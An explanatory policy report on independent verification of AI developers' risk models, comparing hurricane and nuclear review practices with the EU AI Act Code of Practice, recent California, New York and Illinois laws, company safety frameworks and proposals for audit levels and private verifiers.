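AI systems change far faster than reactors or hurricanes. The physics of a reactor doesn't change from year to year, and a pump that engineers tested a decade ago may still be in service. Hurricanes are less stable, as the argument over the five-year forecast shows. Florida's current review will take at least 18 months from the adoption of the standards to the first votes, and by then a developer would probably have replaced its AI system several times. A verifier could save time by reviewing the risk model's structure once and then checking only what each new system changes, much as Florida's auditors do.

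Hurricane modellers also share public records of past storms, and nuclear operators pool data on equipment failures. No comparable record exists for AI-assisted crime.

Unlike hurricanes, criminals can study a risk model and choose a weaker target. Suppose filters block 90% of requests for help with one kind of attack and none for another. If criminals divide their requests equally between the two, the filters block 45%. If they learn about the gap and all switch to the second kind, the filters block nothing. A verifier therefore has to consider how attackers would respond to the safeguards, which past data may not show.

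Nuclear regulators combine probabilities with fixed requirements. A plant must keep several layers of protection and adequate safety margins even if, according to its model, it could manage with fewer. Touzet and colleagues found a similar mix of probabilities and firm guarantees in all five industries they examined, and recommend it for AI. They warn that developers can't yet give strong guarantees because training, not human design, determines how an AI system works inside. An AI verifier can check that a developer has several safeguards, but has much less basis for judging how each would fail or whether they would all fail together.

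Several of these practices need little more than a developer's consent, while others depend on data or legal powers that AI verifiers don't have.

| Practice | What it depends on | Could an AI verifier use it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Published standards for what a model must contain | Enough agreement among experts | Yes, in rough form |
| The same test cases for every developer | Developers' cooperation | Yes |
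| Reviewers present while experts give their estimates | An invitation before the panel meets | Yes |
| Closed sessions for secret evidence | Confidentiality terms that allow a public verdict | Yes, if the developer agrees |
| Reports of any change above a set size | A developer that reports promptly | Partly, because the verifier can't suspend the model |
| Comparison with claims and equipment failures | Shared records of harm | Only for common steps, such as phishing |
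| The verifier's own model of each system | Inside information, staff and money | Only a crude version |
| Refusal or suspension | Legal authority | No |

A hurricane model vendor that refuses to disclose its trade secrets in the closed session fails the review, and its customers can't use the model to justify premiums in Florida. Voluntary reviews of AI risk models lack this legal authority, so a developer can refuse to disclose evidence and still release its system. The verifier must then decide whether to accept less evidence or withdraw.

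## What do AI laws, company commitments and proposals provide for?

A law could stop a developer that refuses to show its evidence from releasing a system. By late 2026, the European Union and three US states had laws on the most serious risks from AI, but none requires an outsider to check whether a risk model is sound. The strictest US law requires an auditor to check whether the developer followed its own procedure.

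| Instrument | Date of effect | Who checks the developer's work? | Must anyone check the risk model itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Legal duties since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | The EU's AI Office, and outside evaluators who test the AI system | No, but the AI Office receives an account of it and can ask questions |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | State officials, if they suspect a violation | No |
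| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | State officials | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from January 2028 | An auditor that the developer hires every year | Probably not, because the audit covers compliance |
| California SB 813 | January 2027, with criteria due by January 2028 | A state-designated organisation, if the developer wants one | No |
| California AB 1405 | Registry due by January 2029 | A registered auditor, if there is an audit | No |
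| White House Accord | Signed in September 2026 | An outside auditor or evaluator, by voluntary promise | No |

### The EU's AI Office

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as large-scale cyberattacks. Developers can show that they comply by signing the Code of Practice. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

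That chapter covers risk models. A signatory writes scenarios, models each risk, estimates its likelihood and severity, and uses criteria set in advance to decide whether the risk is acceptable. The estimate can be a number or a description. Stelling and colleagues note that signatories must give the AI Office, which supervises these models, a safety framework that meets the Code's criteria. Signatories also send it a report on each model's risks.

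Signatories also agree to let independent evaluators test their systems, unless a system is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer searched for a qualified evaluator but could not appoint one. The AI Act itself only recommends outside evaluators, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). In the invented example, such evaluators could rerun the hacking test behind the 8% success rate, but they would not have to check whether there are 200 criminal groups or 250.

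Of all the bodies in these laws, the AI Office comes closest to a verifier. It didn't help write the risk model, and it can demand more information and appoint independent experts to evaluate an AI system. But it doesn't have to repeat a developer's calculation, and the public sees a summary at most. The Code defines "state of the art" only in general terms, as the forefront of research, governance and technology that goes beyond best practice. A poor method could therefore fall short of that standard even if every developer uses it, but the Office would struggle to show this while specialists disagree about which methods are best.

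### California and New York

California's governor approved *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect the following January. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model. They must describe how they use third parties, but they don't have to use any. The state can seek up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues say it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

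New York's RAISE Act and the later Illinois law follow the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Neither California nor New York requires an audit.

These laws also cover a narrow set of risks. Under the Illinois law, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. The invented model falls outside this definition because its $280 million a year comes from separate thefts of $2 million each. The definition also covers cyberattacks only if the AI system acts without meaningful human oversight or escapes its developer's or user's control, but in the example criminals direct the attacks. A developer could therefore exceed the $250 million tolerance many times over without the Illinois law requiring it to assess that risk.

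### The first compulsory audit

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 in early July 2026. The law takes effect in January 2027, but some duties start a year later, including the yearly audit and the duty to publish and follow a safety framework (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The audit requirement applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls the audit a significant step beyond the other two states' laws.

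Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor mainly verifies compliance, although Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the new requirement as "independent verification". The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the rules on frameworks, explains any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls.

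Suppose a developer promises in its framework to have at least five specialists estimate the success rate before each release, and to hold back any system whose estimated risk exceeds its tolerance. The developer asks nine specialists, gets an estimate of $248 million, which is within its tolerance, and releases the system. The auditor can confirm that the developer kept its promise even if it chose those nine because they were optimistic. A vague framework is easier to comply with than a demanding one, because a developer that promised only to consult experts "as appropriate" might comply without asking anyone.

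The audit could be broader than this. The same part of the Act forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor might have to check whether a published estimate fits the evidence in the developer's files. However, the ban exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. A developer that had agreed its risk model with an auditor could use the agreement as evidence that it met both conditions.

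Illinois will also let developers comply with an equivalent federal law instead, if that law requires outside audits of their "assessment of catastrophic risks". This wording suggests that legislators expected auditors to examine the assessment itself. It will not be clear how auditors interpret the Act until they start work in 2028.

The auditor will have a legal right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send it to the state. Illinois officials can request access to the report, but the Act provides for redactions there too, so they have no clear right to see the full report. A separate verifier has no access to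 it.

The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. But the Act doesn't expressly stop an auditor from checking a risk model it helped write. It requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which for accountants include limits on auditing their own work, but it doesn't specify which standards apply to AI. If the developer has fallen short, the auditor also recommends improvements and may assess the results a year later. Florida forbids auditors of hurricane models to give such advice.

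The Act fines developers up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, but sets no penalty for a careless auditor. In the earlier example, a lenient estimate was worth $20 million to the developer.

Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only because the law requires it. Californian legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan argues that strong legal requirements can prevent testing done for show. But a company can meet the Illinois requirement with a modest framework and good records.

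### California's designated verifiers

California's SB 813 uses the term "independent verification organizations", but the state removed most of their intended powers before the bill passed. According to the law firm Pillsbury, private organisations would have certified developers under the first version, and certified developers would have gained some legal protection. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed private verifiers, as the bill's source.

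In July 2026 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed a version of the bill that included a state commission and an "advanced safety standard" that verifiers could use to assess AI systems. Legislators removed the commission and the plan for state safety standards on 24 August, and the software industry group BSA welcomed the change. The governor signed the bill on 9 September.

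The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating these organisations. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks from an AI system and identify suitable methods for doing so, which is much of the expertise a verifier needs. It can suspend or end a designation over a conflict of interest. But the audits it describes cover the controls a company needs to comply with state law, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary.

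A developer could still hire a designated organisation to check a risk model that another auditor had helped to write. The developer would have little legal reason to do so, because an audit that meets an identified standard is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't decide the case. The organisation would also have no risk tolerance set by the state to compare the model's result with.

A companion law, summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bars unregistered auditors from doing audits of this kind from 1 January 2029. Registered auditors must refuse a client if a financial, business or other relationship would be expected to impair their independence. That rule might be read to cover helping to write the client's risk model. Auditors also can't seek a job with a client during the audit. Earlier drafts would have made them wait 12 months after the audit before taking one.

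California may go further. The governor asked a group of experts to report in November 2026 on whether the state should require evaluators inside the most advanced AI companies, and whether it should define what counts as an adequate audit. A definition that included validating the risk model would fill the main gap in the two new laws.

### Federal promises and a stalled bill

On 29 September 2026, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the voluntary White House Accord. They promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. A company could keep the promise of outside assessment by hiring an evaluator to review its testing procedure, without showing anyone its risk model.

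The promise also lets the companies decide how much time the evaluator gets. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard under which several evaluation groups disclose their working conditions, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio agreed to five days for OpenAI's Astra model and got four, so it reduced the scope of its work, NPR reported. Checking a risk model would take longer, since even one panel of experts may need weeks.

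The Frontier Act, a bill in Congress, would require testing under federal law. As of early October, it had some support from both parties but had not received a committee vote. If it required only tests, it could not replace the Illinois audit under that state's rule on equivalent federal laws, though Congress could still override the state law directly.

### What the companies' frameworks promise

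The state laws rely on developers' own frameworks, so a weak framework weakens enforcement. In Stelling and colleagues' December 2025 rating of 12 companies, Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best practice among its competitors on every criterion would have scored 54%, so a lack of known methods doesn't fully explain the low scores.

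One of the rating's 65 criteria is whether third parties validate the company's risk models. Risk modelling falls under risk identification, a category where the median score was 16%. A company that copied the best practice on every criterion in that category would have scored only 47%. Internal oversight was also weak, with seven of the 12 frameworks scoring zero on the use of internal audit.

Many of the companies' commitments are also so flexible that they are hard to break. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. Some judge their risk relative to competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its commitments. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification.

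The rating uses a demanding benchmark from SaferAI's own earlier proposal, which borrows from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The rating also predates Anthropic's 2026 risk reports and METR's reviews of them. Those reviews are evidence of better practice at one company, but a compliance auditor can enforce only what the company's framework commits it to do.

### Grading an audit by what the auditor takes on trust

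Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to rely on the company.

| Level | What the auditor does | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Relies heavily on information from the company, mostly about a particular system | The best existing practice, and the proposed starting point for all frontier AI |
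| 2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at the whole company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| 3 | Takes still less for granted across systems, staff and procedures | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Can rule out deception serious enough to affect the findings | Not yet feasible |

A higher level would help most when a developer withholds evidence. At level 4, an auditor in the invented example could be confident that the developer had not hidden four of its five hacking tests. But the auditor could still make the same honest mistakes as the developer. If both overlooked the 50 new criminal groups, the estimate would be just as wrong at level 4 as at level 1, and readers might trust it more.

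To address part of this problem, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and criteria instead of just validating the company's. They also propose standard contract terms that make it harder for a company to shop for a favourable auditor. Each audit would list its assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. For example, an audit of the $280 million estimate could lapse when the developer connects a new hacking tool to the system.

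### Letting a regulator set the tolerance

Touzet and colleagues sketch a division of labour in which the law would require developers to build risk models, and a regulator would compare the audited results with a set tolerance before certifying a system for release. The developer and its auditor could then no longer choose $250 million as the limit.

Developers and auditors could still negotiate the inputs. A regulator that receives an agreed estimate of $248 million and compares it with $250 million has only checked which number is larger. To find out whether the estimate should have been $280 million, the regulator would need staff who can question the experts and rebuild the calculation. Bank supervisors have such staff, and they still approved models that underestimated defaults. Touzet and colleagues leave open who should do the modelling and the auditing, and how they should share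 the results.

### Competing private verifiers

In 2023 Gillian Hadfield, now at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed that governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Companies would have to hire one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete to develop better and cheaper methods. Fathom's version would be voluntary and use independent verification organisations. Developers that joined would get partial protection from liability.

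In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, policy analyst Keller Scholl objects to both plans. He argues that a verifier paid by developers has a reason to meet the government's minimum standard as quickly and cheaply as possible. His main precedent is the credit-rating agencies, which had government approval but still competed for the banks' business before 2008. He also notes that the accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, faced a fine of only $745,000. Customers may not correct the problem either, because much of the harm from an AI system may fall on people who never bought it. The buyer of a building, by contrast, wants strict fire rules because a fire could harm them.

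Proponents answer that the government would judge verifiers by results and withdraw the licence of any whose clients missed the required outcomes. This could work for common harms. If one verifier's clients were linked to three times as much phishing as another's, officials could see the difference within a year. Competition between verifiers on speed and cost would then be useful, because their clients would still have to meet the required outcomes.

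For rare disasters the answer is much weaker. Suppose the government accepts a 0.1% annual chance of a disaster, and a lenient verifier approves a system with a 1% chance. The probability of ten years without a disaster is

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90% for the system that the lenient verifier approved

0.999¹⁰ ≈ 99% for a system that just meets the limit

The lenient verifier would most likely keep its licence for a decade and win customers from stricter competitors. The government would have proof only after the disaster had happened.

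Random assignment would stop developers from choosing the most lenient verifier, but Scholl says it would also remove the competition that is supposed to improve methods. A government could keep some competition and some protection against lenient verifiers by letting developers choose their first verifier and randomly assigning a second one to repeat part of the work, much like the back-checks in Gujarat.

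### Who would check a model that the auditor helped to write?

None of these laws and proposals was designed for an auditor who helped write the risk model, so what they provide for depends on who else is involved.

| Arrangement | Who could check the agreed model | What they would examine |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The AI Office | The developer's report, in as much depth as the Office chooses |
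| Illinois SB 315 | The next auditor, if the developer changes auditors | Mainly whether the developer followed its framework |
| California SB 813 | A second designated organisation, if the developer hires one | Whatever the contract covers |
| Brundage and colleagues' plan | An "auditor of auditors" | The auditor's conduct and standards |
| Touzet and colleagues' plan | The regulator | The result against the tolerance, and the model itself if the regulator has the staff |
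| Licensed private verifiers | The government body that grants licences | Outcomes, mostly after the fact |

The simplest rule would be that nobody may audit a risk model they helped to write. An auditor of auditors could set this rule and withdraw the accreditation of any auditor who broke it. The developer would then need one organisation to help build the model and another to audit it, which may be difficult while so few organisations are qualified.

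Brundage and colleagues also recommend that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for public analysis of the quality of audits. This would not need a new law, and an insurer that covers a developer's losses has a reason to look for risk estimates that are too low. The analysts would still need the unredacted evidence. If a developer refused to provide it, an insurer could charge more or decline to cover the system.
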